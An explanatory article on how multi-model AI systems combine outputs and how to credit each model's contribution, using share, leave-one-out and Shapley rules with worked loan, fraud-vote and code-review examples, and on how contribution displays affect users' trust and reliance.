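# How showing each model's contribution in combined AI outputs affects user trust

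## Combined outputs, contributions and calibrated trust

Many AI systems put the same question to several models and return one result. For example, a hospital's risk score can be the average of five models' scores, and a language model can write a chat answer based on drafts from three others. The models that contribute are the component models, and the score, decision or text that the system returns is the combined output. Some systems also show users which models took part, what each one answered, how many agreed, or how much each one affected the result. Any part of an interface that shows this information is a contribution display. Whether such a display increases users' trust in the system is a separate question from whether it improves their decisions.

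Suppose a developer asks such a system whether a change to some payment code is safe to merge. The screen shows one answer, that the change is safe, with a small panel below it that reads "2 of 3 models support this answer." Mozilla.ai's post *The Star Chamber* describes a similar tool, which sends code to models from several providers and shows developers where the reviews agree, where they differ and which points only one model raised.

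The developer still has to decide whether to merge, and how much the panel can help depends on facts it doesn't show. The two supporting models may have produced the answer, or a fourth model may have written it and the system counted support afterwards. The third model may have found a real flaw. The two supporting models may also agree because they share a blind spot. This is the problem of correlated errors, which are mistakes that component models make together more often than independent models would.

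### How systems combine models

The simplest systems combine model outputs by a fixed rule, such as an average of scores or a majority vote, and a set of models combined this way is called an ensemble. A model's contribution is the part of the combined output credited to it under some stated rule, and there is more than one such rule even for a plain vote. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the output when the system drops that model. In a two-to-one vote, dropping the outvoted model does not change the result, while dropping either model in the majority leaves a tie. The Shapley value is a model's average effect over all the orders in which the models could join. For a voting ensemble, *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (2021) interprets it as the probability that a model casts the deciding vote when the models arrive in random order.

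Both rules can also credit a model with something other than its effect on the output. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) measures each model's effect on the accuracy of an ensemble of forecasts, which is negative when including the model makes the forecasts worse on average. So a model can change a score a lot and still contribute negatively to accuracy. If a display shows "Model B: 40%" without saying what the percentage measures, people may mistake the model's influence on the score for its contribution to accuracy.

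Instead of using a fixed rule, a system can learn from past cases how much weight to give each model. These weights stay the same from case to case, but a model's contribution can change, so users can't tell how much a model contributed to a particular output from its weight alone. For example, if the score from the most heavily weighted model equals the weighted average of the other models' scores, including that model doesn't change the combined score.

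A router sends each request to one of several models. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies this as combination before inference because the router chooses before any model starts to answer. The chosen model writes the whole answer, so percentage contributions would be pointless; the useful facts are which model answered and why the router picked it. The survey also covers cascades, which try models one after another, ranked mainly by size, until one gives a suitable response. Other methods combine models during inference. They merge short stretches of text as the models produce them and feed the merged text back into every model, so no model produces a complete answer of its own.

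The usual way to combine long written answers is with a synthesiser, a language model that merges or compares the answers of other models. In OpenRouter's *Fusion Router*, according to its documentation, a panel of models first answers the prompt in parallel. An analyst model then compares the answers, without merging them, and lists points of consensus, contradictions, gaps in coverage, insights that only one model had, and blind spots. A further model writes the final answer using that list. A sentence in the final answer may therefore come from a panel model, the analyst (which can search the web itself) or the writer. Unless the request forces it to consult the panel, the writer also decides whether to do so, and it answers alone when the prompt seems not to need deliberation, so a permanent "three models" badge would be false for those answers.

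vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026), from an open-source project for running language models, describes a similar pipeline that keeps a trace of which models took part and what happened. The post points out that when a company offers such a pipeline under a single model name, the name hides most of this.

Models can also work in sequence. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a Critique mode in which a GPT model generates a research report and a Claude model then reviews it for structure and completeness. The reviewer contributes changes, and some of the most valuable ones are hard to display. For example, deleting a false claim leaves no text to credit to the reviewer.

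### What a display can show

The same help page describes a second mode, Model Council, which Microsoft offers through an early-access programme. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. The user gets both reports and a summary of where the models agree, where they differ and what each "uniquely contributes", meaning material that appears in only one of the reports. Unless the user then writes a combined report, there is no single text to divide between the models, so nobody could calculate a contribution in the sense used above.

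It helps to keep apart three things that a display may contain:

- A calculated contribution credits part of a combined output to a model under a stated rule.
- A separate opinion is what a model answered by itself, whether or not the answer had any effect on the output.
- An agreement report, such as "2 of 3", counts or summarises the opinions, usually without the reasons behind them.

A model can easily disagree with the others and still contribute to the combined answer. Suppose the third model in the payment example objects that a retry could charge a customer twice, and the synthesiser then writes that the change is safe provided retries are blocked. The agreement report still shows two of three models agreeing, and the third model's separate opinion is still a plain no, even though that model arguably contributed the most important words in the answer.

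Experiments need the same care, because a quick reading often gives the wrong idea of what participants saw. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The researchers produced these by calling a single model, GPT-5.1, once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both, so the overall advice was not made by merging the other two verdicts. The photo verdict was a separate opinion, and nobody calculated how much the photographs had changed the overall advice. The researchers also note that all three verdicts came from one model and could share its errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between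 independent sources.

Most explanations of AI predictions describe the influence of input features, which also differs from a model's contribution. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants advice from panels of one, three or five AIs on tasks such as predicting whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions. For every prediction, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, to find the three most important features, and a language model turned these into a sentence. A participant could learn that education and working hours drove one AI's prediction, but not how much that AI mattered to the panel. The two are easy to confuse because SHAP is based on Shapley values, which can also divide credit among whole models.

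The decision trees in that study came from a random forest, a method that normally merges many trees' predictions into one. Tsuchiya and Baba instead presented the trees as separate advisors, and they contrast this with earlier work that treats an ensemble as a single predictor. Findings about users who see five separate predictions may not apply to users who see one combined prediction from the same trees, or vice versa.

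### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a system from relying on it, though the two are nearly the same in everyday speech. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and define trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as behaviour, what a person does with the advice. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, but they have to observe people's decisions to measure reliance.

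Trust in a system and use of it often diverge. Someone can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because its answers tend to match what they already think. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire scores for reliance on the AI and how often they followed its advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Higher reported trust in a survey is therefore poor evidence that users will act differently, let alone better.

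Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance, which most of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means avoiding both. This standard is demanding because people have to tell good advice from bad case by case, and a general sense that the system is "pretty good" is not enough to do that.

### First answer, advice, final answer

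If a developer thinks the code is safe, the system agrees, and the developer merges it, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. The judge-advisor procedure addresses this problem. An advisor makes a suggestion, and a judge remains responsible for the decision. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) summarises the older research behind the procedure, which studied how people take advice from other people. In Tsuchiya and Baba's version, participants studied a profile and recorded a first prediction, then saw the AI advice and gave a final prediction. Comparing the two predictions shows what changed after the advice. When the AIs in a panel disagreed, the researchers counted a participant as relying on them if the final answer followed the majority.

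Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this procedure in 2023. Both are now common, with ten of the 22 experiments in the review using the first and nine the second. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer when the user starts wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion in which the user keeps the right answer when the user starts right and the AI is wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and perfectly calibrated reliance would score 1 on each. Both exclude cases where the user and AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, such agreement does not clearly show reliance.

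For example, suppose one group of people answers 100 yes-or-no questions with display A, and a similar group answers the same questions with display B.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right at the end, display A | Right at the end, display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
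| **Total** | | **100** | **68** | **69** |

With display A, RAIR is 14 out of 20, or 0.70, and RSR is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. With display B, RAIR rises to 0.90 and RSR falls to 0.10. Users of display B follow the AI more, might well report more trust in it on a questionnaire, and score one point higher. But they rarely catch its mistakes, and they still do slightly worse than the AI alone, which is right 70 times.

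The extra point comes from the mix of cases. Where the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 20 cases and the user in 10, so a general shift towards the AI raises the total. If those numbers were reversed, the same change in behaviour would lower the number of right answers by four. A display that left RAIR at 0.70 and raised RSR to 0.80 would bring the total to 72, better than the AI alone, with people following the AI less often than they do with display A.

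Higher trust is therefore not in itself a success. Mishra and colleagues found something close to display B in their used-car experiment, where the additional verdicts made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. They did not record people's answers before showing the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from their data. They instead report how often people accepted right advice and overrode wrong advice. Not asking for a first answer is reasonable, since few people write one down before they look at the screen, and asking for one may make them cling to it. But when someone accepts wrong advice, the data don't show whether the advice misled them or they would have made the same mistake without it.

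The word "overreliance" needs checking for the same reason. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional count of overreliance that includes every case where the user's final answer matches wrong advice. By that count, users of display A overrelied in 26 of the 30 cases with wrong advice, but in 20 of those 26 they already held the wrong answer before the AI gave any advice.

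## Calculating contributions to a score or a vote

Three rules are commonly used to divide the credit for a score or a vote among the models, and their results can differ widely. For the same score, one rule may give a model almost a third of the credit while another gives it none.

Suppose a lender uses a weighted average of three models' estimates of the risk that an applicant will default. Model A has a weight of 0.5 and estimates the risk at 0.80. Model B has a weight of 0.3 and estimates it at 0.60, and model C has a weight of 0.2 and estimates it at 0.10. The combined risk is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.60. A loan officer wants to know how each model contributed to that number.

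### Share of the weighted sum

The simplest rule divides each model's term in that sum by the total:

share of a model = (its weight × its score) ÷ combined score

The terms are 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02, so the shares are 67% for A, 30% for B and 3% for C. These shares add up to 100%, are easy to calculate, and can be shown in a pie chart.

C gave by far the lowest risk and pulled the combined score down, but most people would read its 3% share as meaning that it hardly mattered. The rule measures the size of a model's term, and a low score makes that term small however much it lowers the average. If C had put the risk at zero, it would have lowered the combined score even more, but its share would have been 0%.

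Shares also depend on how the lender states the result. If the screen shows the chance of repayment instead of the risk of default, the three scores become 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90, the combined score becomes 0.40, and the shares become 25%, 30% and 45%. C goes from the smallest contributor to the largest, although the models, the weights and the loan are the same. Shares are a poor choice for a risk score, but they suit sums in which every model supplies a separate amount, such as regional sales forecasts that add up to a national total.

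### Leave-one-out effect

For the lender's score, the leave-one-out effect is:

effect of a model = combined score − combined score without that model

After removing a model, the lender has to divide the remaining terms by their total weight so that the weights add up to 1 again.

| Model removed | Remaining terms ÷ remaining weight | Score without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.18 + 0.02) ÷ 0.5 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
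| B | (0.40 + 0.02) ÷ 0.7 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | (0.40 + 0.18) ÷ 0.8 | 0.725 | −0.125 |

Without model C, the risk score would have been 0.725, so C lowered it by 12.5 percentage points despite its 3% share.

B's contribution, by contrast, falls from 30% to zero. In a weighted average, a model's effect equals its weight multiplied by the gap between its score and the average of the other models' scores. A and C average 0.60 without B, and B's score was also 0.60, so the gap is zero. The 30% figure is also correct, because B supplied 0.18 of the combined 0.60. The lender could still need B in other cases. If A had been unavailable, including B would have raised the score from 0.10 to 0.40.

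Leave-one-out effects don't sum to a meaningful total. Here they sum to +0.075, which is neither the combined score nor any other number the officer would recognise, so they don't belong in a pie chart or a stacked bar.

Rescaling the weights is also a choice. If the lender instead counted the missing score as zero, the effects would be 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02. These are the terms of the weighted sum, so they give the same misleading picture of C. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents that Matter* that contribution scores in systems of several language-model agents depend on what the researcher removes or replaces, which combinations of agents the calculation covers, and which outcome it measures. They tested this on planning tasks in Minecraft. In teams with an orchestrator (an agent that assigns the work), removing agents concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles, while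 keeping every role but swapping in a different model spread the credit much more evenly.

Lu and colleagues also tested using a language model to estimate what would have happened without an agent, which avoids rerunning the system. On the Minecraft tasks, these estimates disagreed with real reruns in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team without that agent failed. A lender that averages scores doesn't need this shortcut because it already has every score in the calculation.

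### Shapley value

Leave-one-out only looks at a model's effect on the full group, while the Shapley value averages its effect over every order of arrival. Written as a formula:

Shapley value of model i = sum, over every group S that excludes i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of models, s is the number in group S, and v(S) is the output when the system uses only that group. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the models in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of leave-one-out effects in groups of every size, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out for input features.

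Every order starts with no models, so the calculation also needs an output for the empty group. Suppose the lender uses 0.30, the default rate among its past applicants. Alone, A gives 0.80, B gives 0.60 and C gives 0.10. With rescaled weights, A and B together give 0.725, A and C give 0.60, B and C give 0.40, and all three give 0.60. There are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
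|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.50 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| A, C, B | +0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| B, A, C | +0.125 | +0.30 | −0.125 |
| B, C, A | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| C, A, B | +0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| C, B, A | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| **Average** | **+0.3375** | **+0.1375** | **−0.175** |

In the first row, adding A raises the risk score from 0.30 to 0.80, adding B then lowers it to 0.725, and adding C lowers it to 0.60. B's value is positive overall because adding B raises the score whenever it comes first or follows only C. Adding B last changes nothing, which is the leave-one-out result.

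The three values add up to 0.30, the difference between the baseline of 0.30 and the output of 0.60. Adding up to this difference is one of four conditions, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the others: interchangeable models get equal credit, a model that never changes any result gets no credit, and a model's credit across combined tasks is the sum of its credit for each task.

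But the values depend on the baseline. Raising it by 0.03 lowers every model's value by 0.01, and B's value turns negative once the baseline exceeds 0.7125, even though the models' answers are the same. A display of Shapley values therefore has to state the baseline, which should be meaningful to the user.

Converting Shapley values to percentages of the total makes them harder to read. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes a credit ratio, which divides each agent's value by the total and keeps the sign. In the loan example, the ratios are 112.5% for A, 45.8% for B and −58.3% for C. These figures are correct, but few loan officers will know how to interpret a contribution of 112.5%, so percentage points of risk are clearer.

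Contributions also add up under a simpler version, in which the lender replaces a missing model's score with 0.30 and leaves the weights alone. Each contribution is then the model's weight times its score minus 0.30, with the subtraction done first, which gives +0.25, +0.09 and −0.04. The order of arrival no longer matters, so the leave-one-out effect equals the Shapley value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result for linear models with independent inputs. The two measures differ for this loan only because the lender rescales the weights. The simpler version is accurate if the system substitutes an average when a model fails to respond. If it rescales the weights instead, −0.04 understates the effect of removing C.

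### Decisive and redundant votes

A vote usually has one of two results, so a single model either changes the result or doesn't. Suppose five models vote on whether a payment is fraudulent, and the system flags it if at least three vote yes. A missing model counts as a no vote.

| Yes votes | Leave-one-out effect of each yes vote | Shapley value of each yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 1/3 |
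| 4 of 5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1/5 |

If a flag needs three yes votes and gets exactly three, each vote is decisive. A fourth yes makes each vote redundant, so leave-one-out gives no model any credit for the flag, even though the yes votes caused it. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order in which the votes could arrive and crediting the third yes in each. Each yes vote is equally likely to be third, so the models that voted yes share the credit equally. Models that voted no get no credit under either method.

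A model's weight in a vote can also be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose A, B and C have the same weights as before (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), all three vote yes, and a yes result requires more than half the total weight. A's vote is enough with either of the others, but B and C together reach only exactly half. If the votes are added one at a time, A's vote secures the result in four of the six possible orders, and B's and C's in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B and C have equal influence even though B's weight is 50% larger.

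The same thing happens when a lender turns a score into a decision. Suppose the lender refuses any applicant whose risk is 0.50 or more. Removing A would lower the risk to 0.40 and reverse the refusal, while removing B or C would not. C shifted the score by 12.5 points but had no effect on the decision. If the officer's screen shows a refusal, contributions to the score may not explain the decision the officer is asking about.

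### Near-duplicate models

Suppose the lender replaces A with two identical copies, each with a weight of 0.25 and an output of 0.80. The applicant's combined risk is still 0.60, but two of the three rules now give different results.

| | Share | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as one model | 67% | +0.200 | +0.338 |
| Each copy of A | 33% | +0.067 | +0.205 |
| Both copies, added up | 67% | +0.133 | +0.410 |
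| B, before and after | 30%, 30% | 0, 0 | +0.138, +0.083 |
| C, before and after | 3%, 3% | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.175, −0.193 |

Under leave-one-out, removing one copy leaves the other to supply the same output, so the copies' effects add up to less than A's did, although removing both would still lower the risk by 0.20. Under the Shapley value, the copies split the credit, but together they get more than A had, and B loses about two fifths of its credit. Kumar and colleagues found the same for input features. When a model has two identical features, the credit for all of its features depends on whether the analyst counts them as one or two. A company could raise its total Shapley credit by supplying the same model under two names.

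In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) consider the extreme case in which all the inputs are perfect copies of one another. Leave-one-out gives every copy a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each an equal share, which approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They quote researchers who count equal splitting as an advantage of the Shapley value, but reply that it isn't clear this solves the problem, since a user can conclude from either score that an important input doesn't matter.

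Real pools of models show a milder form of this. Feng and colleagues calculated both rules for four related 7-billion-parameter models, three of them specialised in mathematics, coding or long documents, across four tasks and four ways of combining models. The leave-one-out figure was almost always lower, because the remaining models made up for the missing one. The correlation between the rules was 0.66 for the values but only 0.42 for the rankings, so which model a display names as the "top contributor" may depend on the rule it uses.

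A practical solution is to decide in advance which models count as one. The lender can reasonably treat two versions of a model from the same company as a single entry and calculate the effect of removing both together. Near-duplicates and separate models with correlated errors have no sharp distinction between them, but users can at least understand a rule that groups models by supplier or family, and nobody can change it after seeing the result.

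### Contribution to accuracy

The numbers so far measure each model's influence on one output, not its accuracy. Suppose the applicant repays the loan, so the ideal risk score was 0. The squared error of the combined score is 0.36, and without C it would have been 0.53, so C made the score more accurate. If the applicant defaults, the ideal score was 1. The squared error is then 0.16, and without C it would have been 0.08, so C made the score less accurate. C changes the score by −0.125 in both cases, and the officer reads the display before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay.

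The lender therefore has to calculate a model's contribution to accuracy from past cases with known outcomes, and can do so by averaging the difference in error with and without the model. In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich do this for forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. They show that a model contributes more to an equally weighted average if its own errors are small, if they are in the opposite direction from the other models' errors, and if the other models all make similar errors. In forecasts for Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, the least accurate of nine models contributed the most to the accuracy of the ensemble because only its forecast was too high, which offset the other models' errors.

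The choice of rule matters here too. Kim, Ray and Reich compared ten models over 109 weeks, and three had a positive contribution under their version of the Shapley value but a negative one under leave-one-out. Each of the three improved the groups it joined on average but made the full group slightly worse, so whether it "improves our forecasts" depends on which comparison is meant. The researchers also had to leave the empty group out of the Shapley formula and reweight the rest, because a group with no models makes no forecast and so has no accuracy score to use as a baseline.

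In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar give each model in a vote two scores, one for its contribution to the ensemble's correct decisions and one for its contribution to the wrong ones. In a test with 1,000 small neural networks, the larger networks scored higher on both. A single score for influence would have made them look like the best models, even though it would partly have reflected their influence on wrong decisions.

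Showing each model's own test score and letting users infer its contribution would be easier, but it works badly for language models that exchange, select or rewrite answers. Feng and colleagues compared models' solo scores with their leave-one-out contributions in five pools, using twelve ways of combining models and twelve sets of test questions. They found no statistically significant relationship in 12 of 15 comparisons and a weak one in the other three. Test scores would have worked fairly well for the Covid forecasts, where more accurate models generally contributed more over the whole period. A likely reason for the difference is that an average always uses every model's number, errors included, while a system that selects or merges answers can ignore a good answer or adopt a bad one.

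*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose plans, vote on each other's proposals and share a memory. The smallest model rarely won the right to carry out a coding task, but it had a fairly high Shapley value for accuracy because of its votes and what it added to the memory. A label such as "answered by model X" would not have shown these contributions.

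Outcomes other than accuracy are also worth measuring. Lu and colleagues found that in a team of medical agents, some of the agents that improved the team's diagnoses also lowered its scores for ethical behaviour.

### Objections to the Shapley value

Most published criticism of Shapley values concerns input features, such as an applicant's income or age, and only part of it applies to whole models.

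Impossible inputs are mainly a problem when calculating the contributions of features. To leave out a feature, many methods replace its value with a made-up one. Kumar and colleagues show that a model may then have to score combinations of values that could never occur, so the explanation partly reflects how the model behaves on such inputs. Leaving out model C avoids this problem because A and B still read the complete, real application.

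The Shapley value also counts small groups that nobody would use, which matters when the contributors are models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes misleading Shapley values partly to sets of features that should never have entered the calculation. Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly argue that most of the smaller models in the average predict badly, so their behaviour should not matter. The lender would never decide a case on C alone, yet two of the six orders start with C. Of B's 0.1375, 0.10 comes from the orders in which B arrives first and the calculation compares it with no model at all.

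One reply to this objection is that small groups of models do occur. Models time out, and in the Covid data, Kim, Ray and Reich found that only ten of the 56 teams' models had submitted more than 90% of the forecasts they wanted to compare. But they also found that contributions measured in small groups sometimes vary a lot, which can make the Shapley value unstable. If the system nearly always runs with every model present, the objection seems right, and leave-one-out describes the system better.

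Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. A leave-one-out effect is easier to interpret because it is the change from dropping one input. They see no reason to expect importance values to add up when inputs interact. Defenders of the Shapley value think the values must add up, and *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticizes leave-one-out because its values don't add up when inputs depend on each other.

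The dispute is easier to settle if, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, a set of Shapley values is read as explaining why the output differs from the baseline. If loan officers know that about 30% of applicants default, they can sensibly ask why an applicant's predicted risk is 60% and not 30%, and values that add up to the difference are a reasonable answer. If the baseline is a technical reference value that nobody recognises, it matters very little that the values add up.

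*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction, and none to a relevant one. B looks like a mild case of the first problem, because its value is +0.1375 but the final score stays at 0.60 when the lender removes it. The value is misleading only if someone reads it as a prediction about removal, as an officer would by concluding that the risk would have been about 0.46 without B.

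Such misreadings are likely. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists who used SHAP to explain models' predictions. Many misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Loan officers will probably understand such output no better than the data scientists did.

Recent work on language-model systems tends to use leave-one-out, partly because the Shapley value needs a result for every combination of models. Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out identified the most important agents about as well as the fuller methods. With three stored scores, either method takes little computation, so the lender can choose based only on what the numbers mean. Leave-one-out is the better default for a single score because it describes something that could happen, the removal of one model. The Shapley value is worth the extra explanation when users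 need a total divided among the models, or when redundant votes would give every model a leave-one-out contribution of zero.

### Which rule answers which question

| What the user wants to know | Rule | Answer for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the weighted sum came from each model? | Share of the weighted sum | A 67%, B 30%, C 3% |
| What would the score have been without this model? | Leave-one-out effect on the score | 0.40 without A, 0.60 without B, 0.725 without C |
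| Would the decision have been different without this model? | Leave-one-out effect on the decision | Only without A |
| Why is the risk 0.60 when the usual figure is 0.30? | Shapley value with a baseline of 0.30 | A +0.3375, B +0.1375, C −0.175 |
| Who should get credit for a vote that no single model decided? | Shapley value of the vote | Does not apply |
| Does this model make the system more accurate? | Leave-one-out effect or Shapley value, calculated on errors in past cases | One loan can't show this |

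## Tracing contributions to a jointly written text

The lender could calculate contributions because its system stores three scores and three weights. A synthesiser has nothing comparable. It receives the question and all the component answers as one prompt and writes new text from them. Each word can depend on every answer and on what the synthesiser learned in training. To credit parts of the text to particular models, someone has to compare the text with the component answers or run the system again.

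### Tracing claims

Take the developer with the payment code again, and suppose three models answer separately.

| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| A | The change is safe to merge. Refunds round to the nearest cent. The existing tests cover all the new code. |
| B | The change is safe to merge. Refunds round to the nearest cent. The new code writes customers' email addresses to the log. |
| C | The change is not safe to merge, because a retry after a timeout could charge a customer twice. The new retry code has no tests. |

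The synthesiser then writes: "The change is safe to merge if the team first turns off retries. Otherwise, a retry after a timeout could charge a customer twice. Refunds round to the nearest cent. The existing tests cover all the new code. Release the change to 5% of customers first."

Claim tracing works as follows:

1. Save every component answer before the synthesiser runs.
2. Split the final text into claims, each of which can be true or false by itself.
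3. Compare each claim with each saved answer, and mark whether the answer states it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. Mark the claims that no answer states.
5. Go through the saved answers and list any claims that the final text leaves out.

The first four steps give this table:

| Claim in the final text | A | B | C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe to merge if the team turns off retries | Safe, no condition | Safe, no condition | Not safe | Combined from several answers |
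| 2. A retry could charge a customer twice | No mention | No mention | States | C |
| 3. Refunds round to the nearest cent | States | States | No mention | A and B |
| 4. Tests cover all the new code | States | No mention | Contradicts | A, disputed by C |
| 5. Release to 5% of customers first | No mention | No mention | No mention | Synthesiser only |

The fifth step turns up B's warning about email addresses, which the synthesiser dropped.

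Matching claims to their sources is the hard part because a synthesiser rarely copies a sentence unchanged. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats two statements as equivalent only if a language model judges that each implies the other. This test is sensible for reworded claims, but claim 1 fails it because "safe to merge" implies "safe to merge with retries off", but not the reverse. A strict matcher would therefore label claim 1 as the synthesiser's invention, although the verdict came from A and B and the condition from C's objection. Claims like this need a separate label, such as "combined".

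*PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for checking AI answers against research papers, warns that links attached to whole sentences can hide mistakes when one sentence draws on several sources. Splitting the text into individual claims can help, but each claim has to make sense outside its paragraph. Whoever splits the text must therefore replace words such as "it" and "otherwise" with what they refer to, and a language model doing this can replace them incorrectly.

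A match shows that a saved answer contains the claim, but not that the synthesiser took it from there. The synthesiser might have written that refunds round correctly after reading the code itself. A claim trace is therefore a set of separate opinions sorted by claim, and turning it into percentages would make it look as if each model's contribution had been calculated. Counting matched claims would credit A with 40% of the answer and B and C with 20% each, but it would leave out C's effect on the verdict.

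*Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) raises the question of how a system should credit a merged answer when several models give similar but slightly different responses. The simplest policy for a trace is to name every model whose answer states the claim and let readers see the original wordings with one click. Picking a single source for claim 3 would be arbitrary.

### What synthesisers leave out

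Omissions like that of B's email warning are common. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. An analyst model organised the three answers into a record of claims, conflicts and sources, then wrote the final text from that record in a separate call. Another model judged every text against a detailed list of requirements for each question.

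| Component answers that met a requirement | Final text also met it, with analyst record | Final text also met it, merged in one step |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The merged text left out half the requirements that only one model had met, even with the analyst's record. Some of those omissions may have been good editing. But a user who reads only the merged text will mostly see what the models had in common, and will tend to miss the points only one model made, which were the reason for asking several.

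The analyst's record shows what happened to some of these points. On a question about insurance for investigative journalists, the analyst decided to leave out any ranking of insurers that was not based on a comparison of policy wording, and the final text gave conditional advice instead. The judge marked the answer down for this. Someone who saw only the final text could not have known that the omission was deliberate. However, the record averages 7,150 words, against 4,746 for the final text, so it is better suited to an auditor searching for specific decisions than to a user. It is also unclear whether writing the record improves the answers. The two-step system scored 1.87 points higher out of 100 than one-step merging overall, but 1.69 points lower on the 68 questions where both systems reported the same version of the writing model.

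Instructions to the synthesiser can also cause omissions. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) instructs its synthesiser to add no new content, and to omit a claim or mark it as uncertain if the models' answers disagree and the synthesiser can't resolve the disagreement from them. Omitting the claim leaves no sign in the text that the models disagreed, so marking it as uncertain is better for a contribution display.

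### If nobody saved the answers

Without the component answers, it is hard to tell from the final text which model wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the names from conversations among four to six agents (language models that act in turns) and asked GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.1 to assign each stretch of text to an agent. Both labelled less than 33% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four agents.

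Nian and colleagues' own method slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that only someone with that agent's key can detect. This raised accuracy to between 82 and 87%, but they note that heavier rewriting gradually erases the pattern. A synthesiser rewrites heavily, so the method suits texts in which each agent writes its own passage. Recognising a model by its style has a similar weakness. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that several models are harder to identify when they rewrite a text or combine sources than when they write freely. Saving each model's original answer is much easier than using either method.

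### Regenerating the text without one model

Claim tracing can't show whether C's answer changed the final text. The builder can measure this leave-one-out effect by removing C's answer, running the synthesiser again and comparing the two texts.

Contributions are hard to trace because a synthesiser usually writes a different text each time, even from the same answers. For example, the builder could run it 20 times with all three answers and 20 times without C's, and count how often each claim appears.

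| Claim | With all three answers | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| A retry could charge a customer twice | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tests cover all the new code | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Release to 5% of customers first | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

C's answer produces the warning about retries and usually stops the synthesiser from claiming that the tests cover everything. It has no visible effect on the release advice. But a builder who ran the synthesiser only once without C's answer would have had an even chance of getting no release advice, and could easily have credited that advice to C.

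These counts describe what the synthesiser tends to do with C's answer. The developer's own text includes the claim about the tests even though C's answer makes that claim less likely. Regeneration also has the weakness that leave-one-out has with redundant votes. Removing either A or B leaves the other to supply the claim about refunds, so neither appears to matter. If the models read one another's drafts before answering, removing C also means rerunning A and B, because their answers may have depended on C's draft.

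In the Minecraft experiments by Lu and colleagues, estimating the result instead of running the system often gave wrong answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it, so a claim about causes needs a rerun or a method checked against reruns.

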